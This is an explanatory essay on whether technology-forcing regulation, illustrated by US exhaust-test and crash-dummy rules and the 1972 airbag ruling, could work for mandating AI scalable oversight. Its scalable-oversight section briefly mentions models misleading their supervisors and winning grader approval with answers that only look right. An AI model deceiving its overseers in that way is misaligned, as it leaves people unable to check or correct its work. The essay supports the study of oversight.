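# Measurable compliance and whether technology-forcing regulation can work for AI oversight

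## Technology-forcing rules and the comparison with AI oversight

A technology-forcing rule sets an industry a target that existing technology cannot meet, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Lawmakers hope that firms will invent what they need in time. The usual examples are limits on car exhaust and standards for protecting people in a crash. A government could similarly require AI developers to supervise their systems more reliably than anyone can today. The main objection is that nobody has an accepted way to measure whether supervision has made an AI system behave as its developer and users intend, whereas a laboratory can test whether a car exceeds an exhaust limit.

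### The Clean Air Act of 1970

On December 31, 1970, the U.S. Congress (1970) amended the Clean Air Act to require that model year 1975 cars emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel, an ingredient of smog) than the 1970 limits allowed. Model year 1976 cars had to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars actually emitted. The resulting limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, according to *Milestones*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the law.

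In 1970, nobody could say how carmakers would meet the bill's emissions standards. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes the bill's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, who warned that industries might have to do what "seems to be impossible at the present time." He somewhat exaggerated the difficulty. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the engineer Eugène Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust by chemical reaction, by the late 1950s, but carmakers had not developed it for the mass market. The National Research Council reserves the term "technology-forcing" for targets that someone has already shown to be feasible at experimental or pilot scale. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) requires only that existing technology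 cannot meet the standard.

The law made it illegal to sell a new car without an EPA certificate, and manufacturers could be fined up to $10,000 for each car sold illegally. EPA had 180 days to write the limits into regulations and specify how to measure compliance.

The deadlines then slipped several times. The Act let EPA grant carmakers one extra year if, among other conditions, they had tried in good faith and effective technology was still not available. Five companies applied in 1972, and EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all on thin evidence. According to the appeals court's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973), EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, of which one had met the 1975 limits, and no car had met them after 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required it. Ruckelshaus relied instead on a formula that predicted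 emissions at 50,000 miles from emissions at 4,000. The court agreed that EPA could make predictions but found that it had not shown this one to be reliable, and sent the decision back to him.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year. His ruling set strict interim limits for California, about a tenth of the national market, so that manufacturers would learn to mass-produce converters for that state before fitting them everywhere (the ruling opens the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). For the rest of the country he chose limits he thought most models could meet without converters. Congress postponed the full targets again in 1974. A 1975 article in the Congressional Record gives the deadlines at that point as 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and 1978 for nitrogen oxides. In 1977 Congress moved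 them to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for the other two pollutants, and it loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram.

Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, list the federal limits year by year. Set beside the figures in Ruckelshaus's ruling, the sequence looks like this, in grams per mile:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
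|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim federal limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Original target for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Federal limit, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Catalytic converters came into use before the final limits took effect. According to the National Research Council, no new cars had one in 1974 and about 81% did in 1975. That share must include a great many cars that Ruckelshaus had expected not to need one. These first converters passed the exhaust over small amounts of platinum, palladium and rhodium, which oxidized the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. A later version, the three-way catalyst, also removes nitrogen oxides. It spread in 1981 along with the electronic fuel control it needs.

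The EPA timeline gives 1981 as the year in which new cars first met the amended standards. That date is a little generous, since Chen and colleagues report that EPA waived the carbon monoxide limit for roughly a third of the gasoline cars of 1981 and 1982 and let them emit up to 7.0 grams. Still, the 1981 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about 95% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car, so Congress got most of what it had asked for, about six years late. In *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) use patent counts to measure invention and say their earlier work suggests that the regulation did drive innovation in emission control.

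### Results, equipment and procedures

The exhaust limits were a performance standard, meaning that they set the required result and let carmakers use any engine or device to reach it. Two Japanese companies, Toyo Kogyo and Honda, were planning to sell cars in 1975 whose engines needed no catalyst.

A design standard requires specific equipment or a specific method, such as seat belts in every car. Lee and colleagues note that most American car-safety standards took this form. A management-based rule requires a firm to analyze its risks, plan against them and document what it does. Under United Nations Regulation No. 155, a carmaker must have a system for managing cybersecurity risks in operation before it can get approval for a new vehicle type in the countries that apply the regulation.

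Technology-forcing rules can set a performance standard or, as Lee and colleagues point out, require a particular technology that experts expect to work once perfected. The choice changes what an inspector must be able to check. An inspector can check a seat belt requirement by looking for seat belts in the car. The regulation scholars Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the success of a performance standard depends on the regulator knowing whether a firm meets it, and that designing a good test can be much harder than it appears.

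### Scalable oversight

Developers train today's AI models partly by having people grade or compare answers, then adjusting the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. This works as long as the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. It starts to fail when a model writes more code than anyone has time to read, or a proof that only a few specialists could follow, because the grader may then reward an answer that merely looks right.

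Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that remains reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. In debate, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and a human judge uses the arguments to decide. In AI-assisted critique, a model points out flaws in an answer that the person grading it might miss. In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and test whether it outperforms the weaker model. This simulates people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

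All of these methods aim at aligned behavior, meaning behavior that matches what the developer and users intend, including when nobody checks. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proven debate and similar proposals in practice. An order to use them then would hardly have qualified as technology forcing under the National Research Council's narrower definition, because there was no successful pilot to scale up.

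### Why a mandate might be needed

Oversight takes time and money. Every debate requires extra computation and then a person's attention, and expert review is slower still. A developer that does this work alone may release its product later than a rival that skips it, or charge more, and customers may not be able to see the benefit, so over time the careful developer loses market share. A rule that binds every developer would remove the rival's advantage, which is the main reason to propose a mandate instead of waiting for firms to volunteer.

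Carmakers had faced much the same problem. Leventhal observed that, with the systems available in 1973, better emission control made a car drive worse. He worried about Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors missed the limits and the government relaxed them at the last moment, Ford would already have tooled up for the stricter standard and would be selling the less attractive car. A mandate for AI oversight could hurt a careful developer in the same way if the government announced it and then backed down.

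### The argument against a mandate

No published author appears to have made the full case that technology forcing would fail for AI oversight. The argument below combines claims that different people have made separately.

1. The rules for car exhaust worked partly because regulators could tell whether a car met the target.
2. No accepted test tells a regulator whether oversight has produced aligned behavior.
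3. A regulator therefore cannot enforce a mandated result, because it cannot show which developers have missed it.
4. A regulator could enforce a mandated method, such as debate, but without a test nobody can know that the method helps.

If all four hold, a government could choose between a rule that it cannot enforce and a rule that may do nothing.

Coglianese and Nash supply the general principle behind the first premise, though they were writing about diesel engines, not AI. The 1970 law also offers some support. In it, the U.S. Congress ordered emission limits and measurement techniques together. It also wanted carmakers to pay for repairs when a properly maintained car failed an official emissions check within its useful life and its owner faced a penalty. Congress was willing to set limits that no car in production could meet, but it delayed this repair duty until EPA had determined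 that a sound test existed for cars in actual use and that its results could be correlated with those of the certification test.

A test alone does not force anyone to comply. The fine of up to $10,000 per car and the ban on selling uncertified models also mattered, although Leventhal thought the government would never really shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. Gerard and Lave compare the exhaust rules with the government's 1969 airbag mandate and argue that how agencies carry out such policies strongly affects the resulting technology. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to credibility. On this account, carmakers had more to gain by fighting the car-safety agency, which could postpone its own deadlines, than by fighting EPA, which needed an act of Congress to do so. Lee and colleagues reply that this explanation treats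 the technology as a black box and overlooks how much carmakers depended on their suppliers. The airbag rule also ran into a dispute over its crash dummy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one cause.

Lead time also mattered. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare tools and factories before a model year began, and Ford said a significant design change took it 44 to 60 months, according to Chen and colleagues. The 1970 law gave carmakers roughly four years to comply, but they took about ten.

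None of this defeats the first premise, which claims only that EPA could not have enforced the fines and deadlines if it had been unable to tell whether a given car had failed. The fourth step is easier to doubt. Engineers could crash-test seat belts before anyone made them compulsory, and no equivalent test exists yet for debate or critique. But regulators sometimes require a technology based on expert opinion, and a government might reasonably order a cheap precaution without proof that it works. The step is more persuasive when the method is expensive, or when firms and the public would take compliance as evidence of safety.

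### Repeatability, validity and ground truth

A compliance test is a fixed procedure whose result determines whether a regulated product meets a rule. Most procedures that produce a number would make poor compliance tests.

A test is repeatable if it gives the same result each time it is run on the same object. Without repeatability, a firm could fail one test and pass the next with an identical product, and no court would uphold the fine. Ruckelshaus had this trouble with the carmakers' own data in 1972. In a passage that Leventhal quotes, he complained that in most cases the companies had not repeated their tests, even when a result departed significantly from the trend. EPA was therefore unsure what the high readings meant.

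Validity is the degree to which a test result predicts the real-world outcome that matters. Leventhal raised the issue when he asked whether ordinary drivers would pay for the maintenance that EPA's forecast assumed, only to reduce their emissions. If they would not, the forecast might be accurate for a well-maintained test car but not for the cars on the road. A repeatable test is not necessarily valid. A questionnaire could give an AI model the same score every time but predict little about what the model does when customers use it.

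Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the method being tested. For exhaust, it is the amount of a gas, which an instrument can measure without relying on the carmaker's claims. For AI oversight, Bowman and colleagues propose that experts check what non-experts achieved with a model's help, and their first experiment used questions with known answers. Both approaches provide ground truth only for tasks that somebody can already do. Scalable oversight is meant for harder tasks, where no expert has an answer to compare with.

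## How tailpipe and crash tests decide compliance

EPA enforces the exhaust limits with a laboratory test that turns a car's emissions into a few numbers. American crash-safety rules rely on a test that similarly turns the forces on a dummy into numbers. Whether a manufacturer can lawfully sell the car depends on these results. The exhaust test measures the pollutants themselves, but a dummy can't be injured, so the crash test measures forces and movements that researchers have linked to injury.

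### The Federal Test Procedure

In the Federal Test Procedure, a driver drives a car through a simulated city trip indoors while instruments collect its exhaust. EPA uses the procedure on prototypes before it certifies a model, on cars from the production line, and on cars already in use, according to its *Federal Test Procedure Review Project* (1993).

The simulated trip is based on a real drive. In the mid-1960s, employees of California's Vehicle Pollution Laboratory recorded their commutes in an instrumented 1964 Chevrolet. They then found, by trial and error, a 12-mile route near the laboratory that made similar demands on the engine. Six drivers from EPA's West Coast laboratory later drove this route in a 1969 Chevrolet. The engineers threw out one recording because its accelerations were much harder than those in the others, and picked the one of the remaining five whose total time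 was closest to the average. They cut the trip to 7.46 miles to match the average Los Angeles trip. They also reduced any acceleration above 3.3 miles per hour per second, because the test equipment could not handle more. The resulting schedule averages 19.6 miles per hour, with a top speed of 56.7.

The car drives this schedule on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turns under the wheels while the car stays in place. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016), which collects the rules of US federal agencies, gives the sequence:

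1. The laboratory sets the dynamometer to imitate the car's weight, air drag and rolling resistance on a level road. Weights come in steps, so any car between 3,313 and 3,437 pounds runs as if it weighed 3,375.
2. The car stands with its engine off for 12 to 36 hours, normally at 20 to 30 °C.
3. The driver starts the cold engine, and sampling begins at the same moment. The driver puts the car in gear after 15 seconds and starts to accelerate 5 seconds later.
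4. After 505 seconds the equipment stops filling the first sample bag and starts on a second. The driver completes the schedule, which takes about 23 minutes in all, and turns off the engine.
5. About ten minutes later the driver restarts the warm engine and repeats the first 505 seconds. This exhaust goes into a third bag.

The procedure separates cold from hot starts because their emissions differ greatly. A cold engine needs extra fuel to run, and a catalytic converter does little below roughly 600 °F. EPA estimated that emission rates during a cold start were 20 to 100 times those of a warm engine running on its ideal mixture of air and fuel. A well-maintained car of the early 1990s emitted most of its pollution in the first tenth of the test. EPA added the hot restart for model year 1975 because a single drive from a cold start poorly represented how customers used their cars.

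### From gas readings to grams per mile

An engine produces more exhaust when it accelerates than when it idles, so a bag filled at a steady rate straight from the tailpipe would contain too large a share of idling exhaust. To correct for this, the sampling system mixes the exhaust with air and pumps the mixture at a constant rate, so that the share of exhaust in the mixture rises when the engine produces more. A small, steady sample of the mixture therefore represents the whole drive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exhaust gas sampling system* also requires the laboratory to measure the mixture's total volume, which it can do by counting the pump's revolutions.

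A different instrument then analyzes each gas. A flame ionization detector burns the sample and measures the electrical charge that the hydrocarbons release. An infrared analyzer measures how much light the carbon monoxide absorbs. For nitrogen oxides, the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) specifies chemiluminescence, which measures light from a chemical reaction. The laboratory also samples the surrounding air and subtracts any pollution already in it.

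The laboratory calculates the mass of a pollutant by multiplying the volume of the mixture by the pollutant's density and concentration. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculations; exhaust emissions* (2011) works through a case with 2,595 cubic feet of mixture and 280 parts per million of carbon monoxide. At a density of 32.97 grams per cubic foot, that comes to 23.96 grams for the first bag. The laboratory also corrects nitrogen oxide readings for the humidity of the room, which in this case lowers the reading by about 6%.

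The final formula combines the three bags:

Grams per mile = 0.43 × (C + S) / (miles for C and S) + 0.57 × (H + S) / (miles for H and S)

C is the mass in grams from the first 505 seconds after the cold start, H is the mass from the same period after the hot start, and S is the mass from the rest of the schedule. S appears twice because the laboratory normally measures the rest of the schedule only once and uses the result for both trips. Under these weights, 43% of trips start cold and 57% start hot.

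Suppose a car produces these amounts of hydrocarbons (the readings are invented):

| Part of the test | Hydrocarbons (grams) | Distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, first 505 seconds (C) | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Rest of the schedule (S) | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Hot start, first 505 seconds (H) | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The cold trip gives 5.1 grams over 7.5 miles, or 0.68 grams per mile. The hot trip gives 1.5 grams over 7.5 miles, or 0.20 grams per mile. The weighted result is 0.43 × 0.68 + 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.406 grams per mile, so the car narrowly meets the limit of 0.41. If the cold start had produced another 0.3 grams, the result would have been 0.424 and the car would have failed.

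### The test and real driving

EPA tests in a laboratory because it needs repeatable results. The price is that the simulated trip may not match how people drive. In 1990 Congress told EPA to check, and the agency put recorders in 113 vehicles in Baltimore, where each stayed for seven to ten days. EPA found large differences:

| | Federal Test Procedure | Baltimore drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (mph) | 19.6 | 24.5 |
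| Top speed (mph) | 56.7 | almost 95 |
| Hardest acceleration (mph per second) | 3.3 | 15 |
| Average trip (miles) | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Starts with a cold engine | 43% | under 25% |
| Starts with a hot catalyst | 57% | about 30% |

The last two rows are consistent. A catalyst cools much faster than an engine, and almost 40% of the stops in Baltimore lasted between ten minutes and two hours, long enough in many cases for the catalyst to go cold while the engine stayed warm. The sample was small and EPA recruited it at two vehicle inspection stations, so the exact percentages may not hold for other cities. But about 18% of driving time involved combinations of speed and acceleration that the test did not include, which is too much to attribute to sampling error.

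This mattered because manufacturers had designed cars around the test. A three-way catalyst works best when the engine receives almost exactly the amount of air it needs to burn its fuel. In the early 1990s, engineers kept engines at that mixture as much as possible during the Federal Test Procedure, and a warm catalyst could then remove more than 98% of the hydrocarbons and 99% of the carbon monoxide. Under hard acceleration, many cars switched to a mixture with more fuel to increase power and keep the catalyst from overheating. Their hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions then rose by almost as much as in a cold start. In The University Record's *U report*, Robert Goodwin, a physics graduate student who studied emissions data for 1993 models, also reported a "big difference" between official results and real-world driving.

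That pattern is good evidence for the first premise of the argument against an AI mandate, that the rules worked partly because regulators could measure exhaust. Cars were very clean in the conditions EPA tested and much dirtier in some it did not. Engineering explains part of the gap, since high loads can damage a catalyst, but manufacturers also had little legal reason to solve a problem that never appeared in their test results. A fixed test schedule also lets a dishonest manufacturer program a car to run cleanly only during the test.

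EPA wanted to change the procedure only if the kind of driving missing from the test caused substantial pollution and a new test would lead manufacturers to improve their designs. EPA (1995) then proposed revisions that it expected, once new vehicles had replaced the whole fleet, to cut carbon monoxide by 18%, nitrogen oxides by 14% and hydrocarbons other than methane by 8%. By 2016 the regulations included an eight-mile drive with harder acceleration and a shorter one with the air conditioner on. EPA could correct the test because it could find the error independently, by recording how people drove, reproducing that driving in a laboratory and measuring the gas.

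### The frontal barrier test

In a frontal crash, the car hits something, and a moment later the people inside may hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windshield. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety agency, calls this second impact a "second collision" in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), a rule that set new air bag requirements. To test how well a car protects people from the second collision, a laboratory drives the car into a rigid barrier with dummies in the front seats.

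The rule required tests at 20 to 25 miles per hour with unbelted dummies and at up to 30 with belted ones. Manufacturers had to start meeting these requirements in September 2003. In September 2007, the maximum speed for a belted dummy the size of an average man began to rise to 35 miles per hour (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, 2001).

The average-man dummy is a Hybrid III. Its sensors record the acceleration of the head and chest, how far the chest compresses, and the loads on the neck and upper legs. All of the dummy must also stay inside the passenger compartment. The 2000 rule tightened some of the limits:

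| Measurement on the average-man dummy | Earlier limit | Limit in the 2000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head Injury Criterion | 1,000 over up to 36 milliseconds | 700 over up to 15 milliseconds |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g | 60 g |
| Chest compression | 76 mm | 63 mm |
| Force along the upper leg | 10 kilonewtons | 10 kilonewtons |
| Neck loads | none in the barrier test | a combined score for bending, stretching and compression, plus separate limits |

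One g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car has to meet every limit, so a good head score cannot make up for excessive chest compression.

A crash test gives useful results only if one dummy responds much like another. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) describes dummies as "measuring tools", and laboratories have to check them. One such check, NHTSA's *Hybrid III 50th Percentile Male Head Drop Test* from November 2007, recorded a peak acceleration of 251 g when a dummy's head landed, within the permitted range of 225 to 275 g. The laboratory also had to keep its temperature between 18.9 and 25.6 °C, and the head's sideways acceleration could not exceed 15 g.

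The rest of the setup needs the same care. In petitions against the 2000 rule, manufacturers complained that NHTSA had told laboratories to line up child dummies with the center of the air bag's "tear seam", the line along which its cover splits open. Many passenger air bags had no such seam, so the position could vary with the person running the test, according to the summary of the petitions that NHTSA published with its reply. Other objections concerned how tightly to pull a seat belt around a child seat and whether a dummy's chin might catch on the steering wheel. These details matter because a few inches can change how hard an air bag hits a dummy, and therefore whether the car passes.

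### The Head Injury Criterion

The Head Injury Criterion, or HIC, turns a recording of the head's acceleration during a crash into a single number:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a window of time, in seconds. A is the average acceleration in that window, in g:

A = [1 / (t₂ − t₁)] × ∫ a(t) dt, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂

The laboratory tries every window of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest score.

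Suppose a dummy's head experiences a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds. Raising 60 to the power 2.5 gives about 27,886, and multiplying by 0.015 seconds gives a HIC of about 418, well under the limit of 700. At a constant 80 g, the HIC is 57,243 × 0.015, or about 859, and the car fails. The acceleration is only a third higher, but the exponent more than doubles the score. With a constant 15-millisecond pulse, the car fails above about 74 g.

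The old limit allowed a higher score but used a longer window. NHTSA judged the two limits about equally strict for long impacts and the new one stricter for those under about 25 milliseconds. The comparison also depends on the shape of the impact. An impact with a constant 60 g for 36 milliseconds would narrowly fail the old test with a score of 1,004 and easily pass the new one with 418. In real recordings, acceleration usually rises to a peak and falls again, which makes the two limits closer in strictness.

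### How researchers set the injury limits

Researchers used cadavers to study how much force breaks a skull, because they couldn't run these tests on living volunteers. They recorded the acceleration of each cadaver's head in an impact and then checked for fractures. With enough cases, they could estimate how the chance of a fracture rises with the score calculated from that acceleration.

NHTSA traces the data behind the HIC to a 1971 paper by Hodgson and Thomas on skull fractures in cadavers. The data represented elderly adults, and NHTSA saw no reason to assume that they were the size of an average man. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an industry group, wanted a limit of 779 for the dummy representing a small woman. NHTSA argued that the limit did not need to be scaled for women because nothing showed that the original data described average men in particular. It kept the limit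 at 700 for both the average-man and small-woman dummies.

There were no comparable data on skull fractures and brain injuries in children, so NHTSA adjusted the adult limit for a child's head size and bone strength. This gave 723 for a six-year-old. The agency would not set a higher limit for children than for adults without evidence that a child's head could withstand it, so it chose 700 again.

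The manufacturers' group also wanted a chest limit of 73 g for the small-woman dummy, based on the difference in size between women and men. NHTSA kept the limit at 60 g because many of the women at risk were elderly and had weaker bones.

The HIC is therefore a less direct measure than grams of carbon monoxide. To infer a person's injury from a score, NHTSA has to assume that a dummy's head moves like a human one, that cadavers' bones break like living people's, and that a limit from one group of adults is safe for others. The formula also leaves out head rotation, which can injure the brain without fracturing the skull. But the evidence for the limit came from fractures that researchers could see independently of any dummy or formula, so someone could show it if the HIC predicted fractures badly.

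### Crash tests and deaths on the road

Deaths on the road are a harder test of air bags than anything in a laboratory. NHTSA compared how often front-seat occupants died in vehicles with and without air bags and estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 people between 1986 and March 1, 2000. By April 2000, the agency's crash investigators had also confirmed that air bags had killed 158 people: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. They were still investigating another 38 deaths.

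Tests with the average-man dummy could not have given much warning of the children's deaths, because the dummy sat upright in its seat when the air bag inflated. The children had all been very close to the dashboard. Some were in rear-facing infant seats, but most were unrestrained and slid forward when the driver braked. Air bags have to inflate quickly to catch an adult in a serious crash, and their force is greatest at the start, so an air bag that protected the dummy well could still kill a child in a minor collision.

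In March 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers use a sled test, which jolts the car without crashing it, instead of the barrier test to show compliance for unbelted dummies. This made it easier to install less powerful air bags. Between model years 1997 and 1998, the rate at which pressure built up in air bags fell by an average of 22% on the driver's side and 14% on the passenger's. Manufacturers also moved some driver air bags deeper into the steering wheel and changed how the bags folded.

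NHTSA then compared deaths caused by air bags during the first 27 months that each group of cars was on the road. The rate was 1.43 per million registered vehicles for model years 1996 and 1997 and 0.48 for 1998, a fall of 66%. NHTSA did not attribute all of the fall to the new air bags, because public campaigns had also told parents to put children in the back. The share of infants and toddlers riding there in cars with passenger air bags rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of this change from that of the new air bags.

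These figures cover air bags as a whole, so they do not measure how much safer a car with a HIC of 400 is than one with a HIC of 650. They do support the more modest claim that manufacturers changed their air bags quickly after NHTSA changed the test and that fewer people died from air bags afterward. The 2000 rule then added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. It also required manufacturers either to make the air bag turn off when a child was present or to show that it could inflate without seriously injuring a dummy right next to it.

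### What a pass-or-fail number made possible

The most immediate use of an emissions test is certification. EPA can refuse to certify a model whose prototype exceeds the limits, which keeps it off the market. For car safety, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA hires laboratories to check some of them, and its instructions require those laboratories to calibrate each average-man dummy to the federal specifications. A manufacturer therefore knows how the government will test its car and can run the same test first.

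Tests also make fines much easier to defend. At up to $10,000 per car, the penalty for selling 100,000 uncertified cars could reach $1 billion. Few courts would uphold a fine that large based on an official's impression that an engine was dirty. The 1970 law also required EPA to make manufacturers fix cars already on the road if a substantial number of a given type failed to meet the limits despite proper maintenance. Such a recall depends on testing customers' cars by a method that both EPA and the manufacturer recognize.

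A common scale also lets people compare manufacturers, because grams per mile mean the same thing for a small Honda and a large Cadillac, whatever their engines. If one manufacturer meets a limit that another has called impossible, the regulator has strong grounds to refuse the second manufacturer's request for more time.

Engineers use the numbers as a target and to find faults. In the invented example above, three-quarters of the hydrocarbons came from the first 505 seconds after the cold start. An engineer seeing this would work on warming the catalyst faster, not on reducing emissions from the rest of the trip. Similarly, a crash recording shows when the head's acceleration peaked and therefore which part of the car to change. Engineers can modify the car, repeat the test and see whether the score improves, long before any regulator is involved.

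In its 2000 rule, NHTSA also concluded that no feasible test yet existed for one promising technology. Some suppliers were developing sensors to detect when a person had moved too close to an air bag and stop it from inflating. NHTSA had proposed a test for these systems in 1998, but nearly everyone who commented on the subject called the test unworkable. Two suppliers, Breed and ASCI, believed that a sled test could work, but NHTSA disagreed.

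NHTSA wrote a very general performance requirement instead of banning the sensors, and it invited any company that wanted to use such a system to propose a test. It would publish the proposal for comment and, if satisfied, add the test to the standard. General Motors worried that the first company to succeed would set the terms for everyone else, since later applicants would have to explain why the existing test did not suit their design. NHTSA responded by allowing up to 60 days for comments on the first proposal, twice the usual period.

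A manufacturer could not use these sensors to comply with the rule until NHTSA accepted a test for them. It could use a weight sensor that turned off the air bag for a child, or an air bag that inflated more gently, because laboratories could check both with dummies. NHTSA treated the devices differently even though all of them were meant to prevent the same deaths.

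## The 1972 airbag ruling on devices without a test

NHTSA had good reason to want a workable test before it accepted a new safety device. Almost thirty years earlier, it had ordered carmakers to develop airbags before the specifications for the test dummy were complete. The carmakers sued, and three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). All three agreed that the government could require technology that did not yet exist. Two of them held that it also had to specify a test that gave consistent results, and that carmakers did not have to meet the requirement until it had.

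### The airbag rule

The rule, Standard 208, required "passive" protection, which works without any action by the people in the car. At the time, only about 20 to 30% of people wore a lap belt, and 1 to 5% wore a lap and shoulder belt together. The rule did not mention airbags, but the carmakers said that nothing else could meet it, and the court saw no reason to disagree.

By August 15, 1975, every new car would have to protect dummies in head-on, angled and side crashes and keep them inside the car in a rollover. In the head-on test, the car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. The dummy's chest acceleration could not exceed 60 g except for very brief peaks, the load on its upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and a score calculated from its head acceleration could not exceed 1,000. A carmaker risked a fine of up to $1,000 for each car that did not comply, with a maximum of $400,000.

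Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and a group of importers asked the court to overturn the rule. General Motors, which had announced plans to put passive protection in all of its 1975 cars, did not join them. The case depended on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which required every safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms."

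### Requiring technology that does not exist

Judge John Peck, writing for the court, rejected the carmakers' argument that the Act allowed NHTSA to require only what existing devices could do. Congress had told regulators to consider whether manufacturers were technologically able to meet a standard, and he thought this instruction would be pointless if standards could cover only finished devices. The carmakers' trade association had also asked Congress to limit the standards to feasible devices that were available or soon would be, at a reasonable cost. Congress had refused, and Peck would not add that limit himself.

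He did set limits on NHTSA, which could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If the deadline approached and the devices still needed work, the agency should consider whether to extend the deadline, change the requirement or abandon it.

Peck also found the rule practicable. Several suppliers were confident in their airbags, and Ford had just begun delivering 200 cars with a front passenger airbag to the insurer Allstate for a trial.

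### Why the dummy failed

Standard 208 required a dummy that met Recommended Practice J963, a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). The Sixth Circuit found at least three faults in it:

- **Neck:** The dummy's neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces that sensors recorded in the head.
- **Chest:** The procedure for checking how the chest gave way under load allowed so much variation that two acceptable dummies could record very different peak decelerations.
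- **Head:** The specification asked for little more than a head shaped like a human one with a pliable covering. It did not say how thick the covering should be, although this affected the readings.

A carmaker could therefore pass with one dummy and fail with another, even if both dummies met the specification and the cars were identical.

Peck's definition of "objective" ruled this out. A compliance test had to produce identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. It had to follow a rational procedure that showed decisively whether a car complied. And its result had to depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

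The evidence against the dummy was strong, and much of it came from people with no stake in defeating the rule. An SAE subcommittee had said that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA's Safety Systems Laboratory and the outside Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory also wanted a fuller specification. General Motors, the carmaker most sympathetic to the rule, complained that the dummy tests were not repeatable, according to *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation (Albaum, 2005). The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that supported the airbag requirement, had warned in 1970 that anyone who wanted a dummy would have to hire an engineer to finish designing it. Peck took his definition of "objective" from that group's comments.

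NHTSA had claimed only that the dummy was the best available, not that it was fully objective. In its defense, the agency promised to publish better specifications later, which Peck thought plainly inadequate because carmakers needed an effective test while they were developing the device. NHTSA also promised not to penalize a carmaker whose own tests showed compliance if the agency got a different result and concluded that a difference between dummies explained it. Peck called this assurance "illusory." NHTSA officials would still have to judge whether the carmaker had tested properly and whether the dummies explained the difference, and the law was supposed to keep such judgments out of the decision.

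He concluded that the government could require carmakers to develop a new safety device, but not to develop the device for testing it at the same time. The Center for Auto Safety objected that this allowed "the tail to wag the dog." Peck replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the dog, and that a manufacturer could attach any tail it liked. The court struck down only the paragraph that specified the dummy. It told NHTSA to write objective specifications and to delay the passive requirement until a reasonable time afterward. The judges also sent back the question of convertibles, since a soft-top car could not pass the rollover test.

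The carmakers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what would happen to a person. Peck did not rule on this question of validity, because he had already rejected the dummy for lack of repeatability.

### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller agreed that the government could force industry to develop new technology but thought the majority had taken away much of that power. If NHTSA could not act without a finished test, the industry could avoid an airbag requirement until someone built a better test dummy. Miller feared that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save many lives.

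Miller's legal argument began with the wording of the Act, which required safety standards to be objective but did not apply that word to test methods. A separate section listed standards and test methods as different things and allowed the government to work with private companies on both. Miller would have defined "objective" as "measurable." The limits on the dummy's chest, legs and head were numbers, so by that definition they qualified even if the instrument for checking them needed more work.

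Miller also drew a strong argument from the amendment that Congress had rejected. The carmakers' proposal would have limited both safety devices and test methods to those that were feasible and available. Peck treated its rejection as proof that Congress wanted to force new devices, yet he imposed much the same limit on tests, and his opinion does not address the inconsistency.

Miller argued that people build better tests when they need them. Nobody had made a sophisticated enough dummy because the need became apparent only with the airbag. He expected dummies and airbags to improve together, and he saw no reason why carmakers should not help develop both. In his view, NHTSA's only duty was to publish the complete specifications a reasonable time before the rule took effect.

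He was less convincing about how engineers would manage until then. Suppose they change an airbag and the dummy's head score falls from 1,100 to 950. If scores from dummies with different necks can differ by that much, the engineers cannot tell whether the airbag has improved.

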